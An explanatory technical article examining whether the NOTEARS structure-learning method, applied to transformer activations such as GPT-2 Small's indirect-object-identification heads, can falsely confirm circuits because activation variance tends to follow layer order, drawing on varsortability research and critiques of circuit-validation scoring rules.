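# Can activation scale that grows with depth make structure learning falsely confirm transformer circuits?

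## What does it mean to learn a circuit's graph from activations?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Much of the work on language models is a search for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that carry out one particular behaviour. Researchers usually establish a circuit by intervening, which means changing what a part outputs and seeing how this affects the model's answer. An alternative that takes fewer resources is to record activations (the numbers that the parts produce) over many prompts without intervening, and give them to a structure-learning algorithm, which estimates a graph of which variables depend on which.

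Suppose a researcher does this with three parts of a model, from layers 3, 8 and 9. The algorithm returns an arrow from the layer-3 part to the layer-8 part and another from the layer-8 part to the layer-9 part. An earlier study had proposed this chain, so the researcher counts the result as support for it. But a transformer computes its layers in order, so the later parts could not have influenced the earlier ones. If later activations fluctuate more, and the algorithm tends to point arrows from variables that fluctuate less to variables that fluctuate more, any arrows it draws will tend to point forward, whether or not the three parts pass anything to each other.

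### The residual stream and its components

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens and keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and whose outputs are added together, so we can treat a single head as a unit. The components of a circuit can be heads, MLP layers or features from a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active directions out of many.

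Layers also contain LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard size. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compare two places to put it. With $x_l$ for the stream that enters step $l$ and $F_l$ for the attention or MLP computation, the updates are

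$$\text{post-LN:}\quad x_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_l + F_l(x_l)\big)$$

$$\text{pre-LN:}\quad x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)\big)$$

A post-LN model rescales the stream itself after every addition. A pre-LN model rescales only the copy that each layer reads, so the stream remains an unscaled running sum whose size can grow with depth. The original transformer was post-LN. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the circuits work below, is pre-LN, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls that placement the current standard. Some recent open models, including Gemma 2, also normalise the output of $F_l$ before adding it, a design that *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) named and studied.

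### What a circuit claims

The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. The paper studies indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must name the person who receives something. For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper proposes a circuit for this task with 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Researchers still use it as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

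In the main path of the circuit, Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" detect that the name has already occurred. S-Inhibition Heads at the end of the sentence use this signal to alter the Name Mover Heads' queries (the vectors that determine where a head attends) so that these heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the name they attend to, "Mary".

Each connection in this circuit is a claim about what would happen if the sending head's output changed. For example, one connection runs from head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero), an S-Inhibition Head, to head 9.9, a Name Mover. Wang and colleagues tested such connections with path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, then inserted the sending head's output from the second run into the first, only along the direct path to the Name Movers' queries.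 They measured how much the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell. Four heads, including 8.6, produced a large drop.

They ran the same kind of experiment one step further back and found that the Duplicate Token Heads act on the values of the S-Inhibition Heads (the content those heads copy). *Case Study*, an online assessment of the IOI work, seems to be mistaken in listing this link as inferred from layer order and never patched. That would be a serious weakness if true, because layer order is equally compatible with a connection to any later head. Head 3.0, one of the Duplicate Token Heads, comes before all 96 heads in layers 4 to 11.

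The reference circuit is imperfect. It keeps 87% of the full model's preference for the right name when everything outside it is held at average values, but Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal reduced the performance of the circuit and the full model by very different amounts. *Case Study* cites later work by Méloux and others that found circuits with different heads and comparable performance. A learned graph could therefore describe the model correctly and still disagree with the published circuit.

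### Graphs and the equations behind them

Structure learning needs one number per component per prompt, but a head in GPT-2 Small outputs a vector of 768 numbers at every token position. The researcher has to choose a position and reduce the vector to a single node variable, such as one coordinate, the vector's length, or its projection onto some direction. Wang and colleagues use such a projection for another purpose when they take the dot product of a Name Mover's output with the direction that raises a given name's score. For *d* components and *n* prompts, the node variables form a table **X** with *n* rows and *d* columns.

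The algorithm fits a directed acyclic graph (DAG) to this table, that is, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path leads back to its start. The usual model behind the arrows is a linear structural equation model,

$$X = W^{\top}X + N$$

where $X$ is the vector of node variables for one prompt, the entry $w_{kj}$ of $W$ is the direct effect of variable $k$ on variable $j$, and $N$ holds one noise term per variable. For a chain A→B→C, with A for head 3.0, B for head 8.6 and C for head 9.9, this comes to

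$$A = N_A,\qquad B = w_{AB}A + N_B,\qquad C = w_{BC}B + N_C$$

A transformer run twice on the same prompt gives the same activations, so the noise term $N_C$ has to stand for everything else that makes C differ from prompt to prompt: the other heads, the MLP layers, the words themselves, and any nonlinear part of B's influence. In this model, the noise terms are independent of one another, which is a strong assumption because they all derive from the same prompt.

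Even when the assumption holds, recorded data often can't determine the direction of the arrows. Suppose both weights and all three noise variances are 1. Then A, B and C have variances 1, 2 and 3, and the covariances are 1 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 2 between B and C. A reversed chain gives the same variances and covariances if C is noise with variance 3, B is ⅔C plus noise of variance ⅔, and A is ½B plus noise of variance ½. If the noise is Gaussian, these values fully determine the zero-mean distribution, so no number of prompts can distinguish A→B→C from C→B→A.

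In both chains, A and C are correlated but become independent once B is known. The same is true of a fork, A←B→C. A collider, A→B←C, differs because A and C are independent until B is known. *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013) gives the general rule that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders with unlinked parents. Equivalent DAGs form a Markov equivalence class, which is all that observational data can identify without further assumptions.

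Further assumptions can identify the correct graph. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) reviews several, including non-Gaussian noise and noise variances that are equal or known. In the example, the forward chain has noise variances 1, 1 and 1, while the reversed chain has 3, ⅔ and ½, so we could rule out the reversed chain if we were justified in assuming equal noise variances. Whether that assumption is justified depends on the units, because multiplying every reading of A by ten makes the forward chain's noise variances unequal too.

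### The NOTEARS objective

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search for a DAG into a smooth optimisation problem. Their method, NOTEARS, solves

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{2n}\lVert \mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}W\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{tr}\big(e^{W\circ W}\big)-d=0$$

The squared-error term predicts each column of the table as a weighted sum of all the columns, including itself, and adds up the squared errors over all variables and prompts. The L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, pushes weak arrows towards zero. With only these two terms and a small λ, the loss would be lowest for a meaningless graph in which each variable predicts itself.

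The constraint rules out that option and every longer loop. $W\circ W$ squares each weight separately, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel. The diagonal of the *k*-th power of this matrix adds up the closed walks of length *k*, the routes that leave a node and return to it in *k* steps. The matrix exponential sums all the powers, dividing the *k*-th by *k*!, and the trace adds up the diagonal. The zeroth power contributes *d* to the trace, so the trace minus *d* is zero if and only if no closed walk exists. With two variables and a single arrow of weight 1, this difference is 0. Adding a return arrow of weight 1 raises it to about 1.09.

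The problem is not convex, so the solver is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, although Zheng and colleagues found that its solutions were close to the global optimum on ten-node graphs. Finally, NOTEARS deletes every arrow whose weight is below a threshold, which was 0.3 in their experiments.

The squared error weights all variables equally, whatever their units. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, therefore treat NOTEARS as a method for the case of equal noise variances. In the worked example, with plenty of data, the squared errors per prompt add up to 3 for the forward chain and 4⅙ for its reversal, so NOTEARS with a small penalty will return the forward chain. It prefers one chain even though the two are Markov equivalent because its objective depends on variances as well as independences.

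### Counting the differences between two graphs

Researchers commonly compare a learned graph with a reference using the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows one must add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other. If the reference is A→B→C and the algorithm returns A→B, C→B and A→C, the SHD is 2, because one must reverse C→B and delete A→C. An algorithm that returned only A→B would have an SHD of 1, because only B→C is missing.

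A small distance can be misleading when the reference has few arrows. The reversed chain C→B→A is also at distance 2 from the reference, and so is a graph with no arrows. The NOTEARS paper tested its method on measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells, with 20 accepted connections. NOTEARS reached an SHD of 22, while an empty graph would have scored 20.

### Norm, mean and variance

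"Activations grow with depth" can refer to at least three quantities. The norm of an activation vector is its length on a single prompt. The mean of a node variable is its average over prompts. The variance of a node variable measures how far it moves around that average from one prompt to the next. Imagine three heads that each write along one fixed direction, and take the amount written as the node variable:

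| Head | Amount written on four prompts | Average norm | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Late | 98, 102, 98, 102 | 100 | 100 | 4 |

The middle head has a hundred times the norm of the early head but no variance. Varsortability, Reisach and colleagues' measure of how well variance tracks causal order, uses only variance. It is the share of directed paths that run from a lower-variance to a higher-variance variable, so the path from the early to the middle head would count against it.

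Large constant outputs like this occur in real models. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that pre-LN transformers develop a few enormous activations which "act as fixed biases". Wang and colleagues switch a head off by replacing its output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which keeps whatever is constant across those prompts and removes whatever varies. Doing this to the middle head in the table, with those four prompts as the reference, would change nothing.

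For a whole vector, the three quantities are linked by an identity. Write $m_k$ and $s_k^2$ for the mean and variance of coordinate $k$ across prompts. Then

$$\text{average of }\lVert a\rVert^2 = \sum_k \left(m_k^2 + s_k^2\right)$$

so a growing norm may come from the means, the variances or both. LayerNorm does not settle which. The σ in its formula describes the spread of the entries within one vector, on one prompt, and dividing by it does nothing to equalise a coordinate's variance across prompts. In a post-LN model with γ = 1 and β = 0, every stream vector in a 768-dimensional model has squared norm 768 at every layer, yet the share of that total which varies between prompts can still rise or fall with depth. In a pre-LN model the norm can climb steeply while the variance of the particular projection in the graph stays flat.

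## Who uses structure learning on activations, and what do they count as confirmation?

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework, dated May 2026, for judging claims that a component of a model performs some computation. It lists 58 tests, which it calls instruments, and covers NOTEARS on two pages, C09 and A13. C09 counts a match between the learned graph and the hypothesised circuit as confirmation of the circuit, whereas A13 treats the learned graph only as a candidate for further testing.

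### One script, two readings

Mechanistic Validity's *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery* describes a script that collects the activations of the heads in a candidate circuit and fits the NOTEARS objective to them. If the learned graph has the expected connections, such as arrows from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers in the IOI task, the page counts this as "observational confirmation of the circuit's connectivity". It recommends the method partly because it needs no prior knowledge of the architecture. But layer order could still influence the result through the activations' variances.

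Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* names the same script and the same objective, but describes the learned graph as "a hypothesis, not a verified circuit". Researchers should then test it with interventions such as activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. The two pages also interpret other results differently:

| Result | Under C09 | Under A13 |
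|---|---|---|
| Graph matches the reference | Observational confirmation of the circuit | The method recovers the structure; interventions should follow |
| Graph has many arrows | The circuit is highly interconnected | Many arrows are spurious |
| Right links, wrong directions | No entry | The directions are wrong but the components are right |
| Extra arrows | Possible undiscovered connections | No separate entry |
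| Missing arrows | Those connections may be indirect or carry no information | No separate entry |

The C09 column includes results that would count against the hypothesised circuit, but none that would count against the learned graph. This weakens the case for treating a match as confirmation, because the researcher has no rule for recognising when the method has failed.

Both pages do list limits. According to C09, the script cannot distinguish direct causal connections from "merely predictive relationships mediated by the residual stream". A13 lists two assumptions that may fail. One is causal sufficiency, which means that no unrecorded variable influences two or more of the recorded ones. A graph of the 26 IOI heads leaves out GPT-2 Small's other 118 heads and all its MLP layers, many of which can influence several of the 26.

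The other assumption, faithfulness, is that every conditional independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online essay on causality in neural networks, argues that no graph over a network's activations can be faithful because each neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. Suppose A feeds B, B feeds C, and A alone determines B. Given A, B is fixed, so B and C are conditionally independent even though B feeds C directly. The problem is probably milder for a graph of a few heads, since much of what determines each head's activation is missing from the data. It matters most for the PC algorithm, which builds a graph from independence tests. A13 lists a PC script as planned.

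Neither page mentions the scale of the activations as a limit.

The rest of the framework is more cautious than C09's scoring table. Its front page says that a single high score cannot validate a circuit, and C09 counts only agreement with circuits found from interventions and from weights as the strongest evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument* matches tests to the framework's criteria but doesn't list NOTEARS for any of them. *Case Study*, the framework's assessment of the IOI circuit and its most detailed example, reports no NOTEARS graph, so it doesn't apply the rule for interpreting a result as "observational confirmation."

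The same result could also count twice. Mechanistic Validity's *Instruments* puts C09 in the information-theoretic family and A13 in the causal family. It defines the causal family as tests that intervene on the model, although NOTEARS doesn't intervene. One of the framework's criteria is agreement between at least two instruments from different families. A single run of the script could meet a literal reading of that criterion.

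### What the script needs to know

C09 describes collecting activation vectors, but its data matrix has only one column per component. Neither page specifies how a head's 768 numbers are reduced to one number, or whether the script standardizes the columns. These details matter because a vector's length and a single coordinate can change differently with depth. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) does specify a rule for a related purpose, reducing each head to the length of its output vector at each token and then correlating these lengths between heads.

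The number of prompts is another concern. A13's example command uses 40 prompts, and the page describes a graph over attention heads and MLP layers, which would have 156 components in GPT-2 Small. Any component with 40 or more linearly independent predecessors could be predicted perfectly on all 40 prompts, whatever the true connections, and only the L1 penalty would distinguish between equally good fits. Restricting the graph to the 26 IOI heads would avoid this but still leave 325 pairs of heads to decide about.

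### The five-edit rule

Under A13, a structural Hamming distance below 5 means that observational discovery "recovers the circuit structure". An empty graph needs one edit per arrow in the reference, so it passes for any circuit with fewer than five arrows, as does a graph with every arrow reversed.

A circuit of three components can't fail the rule. It has only three pairs of components, and each needs at most one edit, so no graph can be more than 3 edits from the reference.

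The same rule is very strict for large circuits. A graph of the 26 IOI heads would have to get at least 321 of the 325 pairs right (98.8%). A method that got 98% of pairs right would need 6.5 edits on average and would usually fail. We therefore learn little from a fixed cutoff unless we also know the circuit's size and number of arrows.

### Is the second method independent?

C09 has one more route to support. If the arrow weights match the scores from another script, the page counts this as convergent evidence from two independent methods. Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* defines the score for a source *s* and a target *y* as

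$$(\text{variance of }a_s\text{ across prompts})\times\left(\text{average of }\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_s}\Big)^2\right)$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. Changing the units of the source makes no difference. If we double every value of $a_s$, the squared gradient falls to a quarter and the variance rises fourfold. But doubling the target quadruples the score, and it also doubles the weight that a linear fit gives to an arrow into that target. If later components have larger activations, both methods will tend to assign higher numbers to arrows that enter later components, so their agreement is weaker evidence than C09 suggests.

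The score isn't independent evidence about direction either. The gradient of an earlier component with respect to a later one is zero because the architecture doesn't let later components influence earlier ones. When gradients are unavailable, C08 instead uses the share of variance explained by a regression. For a linear regression with one predictor, this is the squared correlation, which is the same in both directions.

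It's unclear whether the script computes this score. According to Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, a script with the same file name estimates conditional mutual information, which doesn't depend on units.

### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learned graphs over sparse-autoencoder features instead of heads. They recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, and averaged it over the tokens of each question. Their autoencoder turned this average into 256 features and kept only the 13 strongest for each question.

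They then took the 64 most frequently active features and fitted a linear model with penalties on arrows and cycles. They did this separately for three reasoning benchmarks, with 300 questions each, and obtained graphs with 226 to 260 arrows. The paper attributes the cycle penalty to DAGMA, a successor to NOTEARS, but gives the NOTEARS formula. It doesn't describe rescaling the features before the fit.

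All 64 features come from one layer, so depth cannot be the confound here, but scale still can be, because the squared error depends on the features' variances. It is also unclear what the arrows' directions correspond to in the model, because the autoencoder computes every feature in parallel from the same averaged vector, and no feature is an input to another. Features interact directly only by competing for the 13 places, where a strong feature can displace a weaker one.

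To test whether the graphs identify influential features, the paper introduces a Causal Fidelity Score. It starts by "ablating" a feature, which means setting its activation to zero, and measuring the effect on the features that its arrows point to:

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{D}_i}\Big\lVert[\mathbf{C}W]_{j}\big|_{c_i=0}-[\mathbf{C}W]_{j}\big|_{\text{orig}}\Big\rVert_1$$

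Here **C** is the table of recorded activations, with one column $c_i$ for each feature, and *W* holds the learned weights. The set $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the features that receive an arrow from feature *i* with a weight above 0.01. The important point is that $[\mathbf{C}W]_j$ is the fitted model's prediction of feature *j*, a weighted sum of the other features. Setting $c_i$ to zero removes one term from that sum, so the formula reduces to

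$$\Delta_i=\lVert c_i\rVert_1\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{D}_i}W_{ij}$$

$\Delta_i$ is the feature's total activation multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing arrows. GPT-2 Medium never runs with the feature removed. An arrow with no counterpart in the transformer would therefore contribute to $\Delta_i$ just as a real one would.

The score compares the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows with 20 random features. It takes the ratio of their effects in each pair, caps it at 10, and averages the results. The learned graphs scored 5.65, against 1.03 for random features. A baseline named after ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in language models, scored 3.38, but Meherab and colleagues note that it omits ROME's tracing procedure and ranks features by the variance of their activations. Another baseline, which ranks features by the size of their activations,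 scored 2.48. Scale probably raises both baselines' scores, because total activation is one of the two factors in $\Delta_i$.

The cap accounts for part of the high score. Many random features have no outgoing arrows, so their measured effect is zero, and the ratio for such a pair usually reaches the cap of 10. Meherab and colleagues conclude that the reported score is a lower bound, which is true of the uncapped ratio. However, they also suggest drawing random features only from those with outgoing arrows, and this could lower the score considerably. If 52% of the random features had no outgoing arrows, and the selected features were no better than the remaining 48%, the score would still be about 5.7.

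Under the same assumption, about a quarter of random feature pairs would reach the cap, and the random baseline would average at least 2.5. The paper reports 1.032 on all three benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with many ratios reaching the cap. Its closing advice is to treat the graphs as partial evidence, which seems right because the score measures a property of the graph more than of the transformer.

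### How common is the practice?

Learning a directed graph from activations alone is still unusual. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) collects thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms in one software library, and none fits a directed acyclic graph to recorded activations. Eleven compare the model's behaviour on pairs of contrasting prompts. The other two work on single prompts, one by learning which components to mask and the other by tracing contributions through the model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) regresses later components on earlier ones and describes the continuous approach to causal discovery as "largely unexplored here".

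The closest other example is *Glyph* (2026), which applies DAGMA to concepts learned from clinical data, together with patient characteristics such as age and smoking status. It standardizes every variable before running DAGMA, presents the graph as exploratory, and warns that arrows may reflect confounding or the choice of threshold.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, also learn graphs among features from a single layer. Arrows between tokens follow the order of the text. The direction of arrows between features at the same token has to come from the data and the model's assumptions, which include sparse connections and independent noise. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) likewise infers an order among hidden features and applies its method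 to language-model outputs.

Some related work avoids the problem of inferring causal direction or uses other evidence. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) infers a causal network over units in a model, but its data include interventions. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) studies functional networks of neurons and relates their structure to how well the model generates language.

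Li and colleagues build their functional networks from correlations, which have no direction. They found that heads in the same layer can look strongly connected just because they read the same residual stream, so their main measure first removes the part of each head's signal that the stream vector's length predicts. They propose using the resulting networks to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

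C09's wording is therefore unusual among methods that learn graphs from activations, but interpretability papers often make causal claims without stating what would justify them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers from four areas of the field and found none with a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would determine the causal answer. Several papers presented validation scores as causal support. Two people coded a sample of 30 papers and also found no such sections, although the exact counts for some other categories depended on the coding rules.

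## How can variance alone tell NOTEARS the causal order?

NOTEARS can choose between Markov-equivalent graphs because its squared error depends on the variables' variances. For two correlated variables, A and B, we can calculate exactly how their variances determine whether it picks A→B or B→A.

### Two variables

Write ρ for the correlation between A and B. In the graph A→B, nothing predicts A, so all of A's variance counts as error. A predicts B, and the best linear prediction removes a share ρ² of B's variance. The errors per prompt for the two graphs are therefore

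$$\mathrm{MSE}(A\to B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(B)$$

$$\mathrm{MSE}(B\to A)=\mathrm{Var}(B)+(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$$

and the first minus the second is

$$-\rho^2\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(B)-\mathrm{Var}(A)\big)$$

An arrow reduces the squared error by ρ² times the variance of the variable it points to, so the reduction is larger when it points to the variable with more variance. The correlation affects the size of the difference, but only the variances determine which graph has the lower error.

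For example, let A have variance 1 and let B equal A plus independent noise of variance 1. B then has variance 2, and ρ² is ½. The true graph A→B has an error of 1 + 1 = 2, and B→A has an error of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so NOTEARS returns the true graph if it has enough data. If we then measure A in a unit half the size, every reading of A doubles and its variance rises to 4, but B's variance and ρ² stay the same. The error of A→B is now 4 + 1 = 5 and that of B→A is 2 + 2 = 4, so NOTEARS returns B→A instead.

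It is easy to change a node variable's units by accident when working with transformer activations. If the variable is the dot product of a head's output with some direction vector, doubling the vector's length doubles every value of the variable.

The L1 penalty doesn't fix this. If the covariance between the two variables is *c* and the penalty λ is smaller than |*c*|, adding an arrow lowers the NOTEARS objective by (|*c*| − λ)² divided by twice the variance of the arrow's source, so the better arrow still starts at the lower-variance variable. Scale also affects which arrows survive the final threshold. With a negligible penalty, an arrow's weight is the correlation ρ times the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If the standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.2, and the usual cutoff of 0.3 deletes the arrow. If the target's standard deviation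 is twice the source's, the weight is 0.4 and the arrow stays.

When A causes B with weight *w*, pointing the arrow at the higher-variance variable is often correct. B's variance is *w*² times A's variance plus the variance of B's own noise, so B varies more than A whenever |*w*| is at least 1 or B's noise variance is at least as large as A's variance. This choice is wrong when the effect is weak and B has little noise. For example, if *w* = ½, A's variance is 1 and B's noise variance is ½, then B's variance is only ¾. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the darts land from their target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

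### Varsortability

To extend this to larger graphs, Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as

$$v=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\ \sum_{i\to j\,\in\,E^k}\mathrm{inc}\big(\mathrm{Var}(X_i),\mathrm{Var}(X_j)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\ \sum_{i\to j\,\in\,E^k}1}$$

Here *E* is the adjacency matrix of the true graph, and $E^k$ shows which pairs of variables have a path of exactly *k* arrows between them. The function inc(*a*, *b*) is 1 if *a* < *b*, ½ if *a* = *b* and 0 if *a* > *b*.

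The chain A→B→C from earlier, with variances 1, 2 and 3, has three paths: A to B, B to C and A to C. All three run from lower to higher variance, so *v* = 1. If we double every reading of A, the variances become 4, 2 and 3. Only the path from B to C still runs from lower to higher variance, and *v* falls to ⅓. Standardizing all three variables makes every comparison a tie, so *v* = ½.

Computing varsortability requires the true graph, so researchers can usually do it only for simulated data. In simulations it tends to be high, because each variable inherits variance from its ancestors and adds noise of its own. Benchmarks also tend to use strong effects, with each weight commonly drawn at random with an absolute value between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of such weights exceed 1 in absolute value, which is enough to give the child a higher variance than its parent if the two have no common ancestor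 and no second path between them.

### Sorting as a rival to NOTEARS

If varsortability is 1, a simpler method than NOTEARS can learn the graph. Reisach and colleagues showed this with a baseline called sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance, runs a sparse regression of each variable on all those before it, and draws an arrow to that variable from each predictor the regression keeps.

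They compared it with other methods on random graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with two or four times as many arrows as variables. Each data set had 1,000 observations and Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel noise. They repeated each setting ten times. The weights came from the range above, and varsortability averaged more than 0.94. They ran every algorithm on both the raw data and a standardized copy.

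On the raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a related method that scores graphs by their likelihood. On the standardized data, performance collapsed for NOTEARS, for the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances, and for a greedy search that adds one arrow at a time to reduce the same squared error. The greedy search doesn't use continuous optimisation, so the squared error is the more likely cause. The learned graphs were often not even in the right Markov equivalence class. Changing the threshold for deleting arrows made little difference to this pattern.

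These results depend on the strong effects in the simulations. In a separate test on three-variable chains, sorting by variance found the right direction in 97.5% of cases when the weights were between 0.5 and 2, but in only 66% when they were between 0.1 and 0.9. After standardization it was right half the time, the same as guessing, although standardized data can still contain other clues to the order.

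Reisach and colleagues also tested how high varsortability must be before sorting helps. They generated ten-variable graphs with varsortability spread evenly from 0 to 1. Above about 0.66, sortnregress did significantly better than the same regression with a random order. Between 0.33 and 0.66 the two did not differ significantly, and below 0.33 sorting by variance did worse than a random order.

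Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57, in the middle range, for the protein data from the NOTEARS paper, using the accepted network as the true graph. Standardizing the data had only small and inconsistent effects. We can't assume that a real data set has the high varsortability of the benchmarks, so an argument about transformers needs measurements from transformers.

The pattern persists when relationships are nonlinear. Reisach and colleagues tested an even cruder method, which sorts variables by variance and draws every possible arrow from lower to higher. They scored it by structural intervention distance (SID), which measures how often a graph would mislead us about how intervening on one variable affects another, so lower is better. In the first type of random graph below, all pairs of variables are equally likely to be linked, while in scale-free graphs a few variables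 have many of the links.

| Type of graph | Average varsortability | SID, sorted by variance | SID, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 arrow per variable | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Random, 4 arrows per variable | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| Scale-free, 1 arrow per variable | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| Scale-free, 4 arrows per variable | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

The relationships in this table are random smooth functions. Varsortability was lower when small neural networks generated the data. It averaged between 0.71 and 0.83, depending on the type of graph, and one graph scored 0.46.

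Newer benchmarks still have the problem. *Composable Causality* (2026) audited its own time-series benchmark and found an average varsortability of 0.93 among variables at the same time step. A version of sortnregress reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means finding every true arrow and no false ones. DYNOTEARS, the time-series version of NOTEARS, reached 0.99.

Variance can still be legitimate evidence, and Reisach and colleagues say that methods should use it if it carries information about causal order. It is hard to know whether it does, because a researcher can rarely check that the data are in the right units. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) argues that researchers often prefer one untestable assumption to another by convention rather than principle. On that view, the assumption that variance follows causal order deserves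 the same scrutiny as more familiar ones, such as faithfulness.

### How the optimiser gets there

So far we have compared the errors of finished graphs. NOTEARS starts with an empty graph, in which every weight is zero, and adjusts the weights step by step instead of listing all graphs and picking the best.

At the empty graph, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to $\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X}$, which for centred data is the covariance matrix up to a constant. This matrix is symmetric, so the first step gives A→B and B→A the same weight. In the original two-variable example, where the variances are 1 and 2, the error at a shared weight *w* is

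$$(1-2w+2w^2)+(2-2w+w^2)=3-4w+3w^2$$

The first bracket is the error in A and the second the error in B. NOTEARS sets the size of its first step to minimise their total, which gives *w* = ⅔. But the best weight on its own would be 1 for A→B and ½ for B→A. On the next step, reducing the squared error therefore raises the weight of A→B and lowers the weight of B→A.

The two arrows form a cycle, so the solver must delete one. Deleting B→A would raise the error by 4/9, while deleting A→B would raise it by 8/9, so the solver keeps A→B, the arrow into the higher-variance variable. If we double the readings of A, deleting A→B raises the error less, and the solver keeps B→A, which is the wrong arrow.

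Reisach and colleagues conjecture that these first steps largely determine the final graph. They call their argument heuristic and say that the behaviour depends on the implementation. For example, GOLEM takes small gradient descent steps, while NOTEARS searches for the best step size and gradually tightens the constraint against cycles.

The argument for scale dependence holds even without this conjecture. If the solver usually ends close to the global optimum, as Zheng and colleagues found on ten-node graphs, the errors of the finished graphs are enough to explain the direction of the arrows. The conjecture matters more for methods whose optimum doesn't depend on scale but where scale may still lead the solver to a wrong graph.

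### Choosing the graph by changing the units

If NOTEARS depends on scale, someone who controls the units should be able to control the graph. *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (Kaiser and Sipos, 2021) reported, independently of Reisach and colleagues, that the method is not scale-invariant, and gave a small example in which standardization hurt its performance.

Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, went further and tried to make NOTEARS return specific wrong graphs. They picked a target graph and multiplied each variable by a constant so that it varied more than its parents in the target. In tests on three-variable chains, forks and colliders, with 10,000 samples each, NOTEARS returned the target graph every time.

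Rescaling can change the graph NOTEARS learns only within limits, because it leaves every correlation unchanged. In data from a chain A→B→C, making B's variance the largest turns B into a collider in the learned graph, but A and C are still correlated, so NOTEARS adds an arrow between them. Rescaling can also turn a fork into a chain, but it can't make a different variable the middle one.

Reversing a chain was also less reliable when Seng and colleagues could not rescale all the variables they needed to. They succeeded in at most 35% of cases, and the success rate fell as the L1 penalty increased, reaching zero at a penalty of 1.

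A follow-up paper, *Learning Large DAGs Is Harder Than You Think* (Seng, Zečević and colleagues, 2024), proved several of these results for any number of variables. For example, if the variances fall steadily along a true chain, the reversed chain has a lower squared error. When no variable has more than one parent, the total error is the sum of all the variances minus, for each arrow, ρ² times the variance of its target. As in the two-variable case, each arrow therefore lowers the error most when it points to the variable with the higher variance, regardless of the other arrows.

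In experiments on ten-variable chains, forks and colliders, NOTEARS again produced the intended structure in every run. Rescaling one variable was often enough. For example, multiplying the sixth variable of a chain by 12 turned it into a collider. Seng and colleagues also obtained the intended local structures in random ten-variable graphs and in the protein data, although other arrows often changed too.

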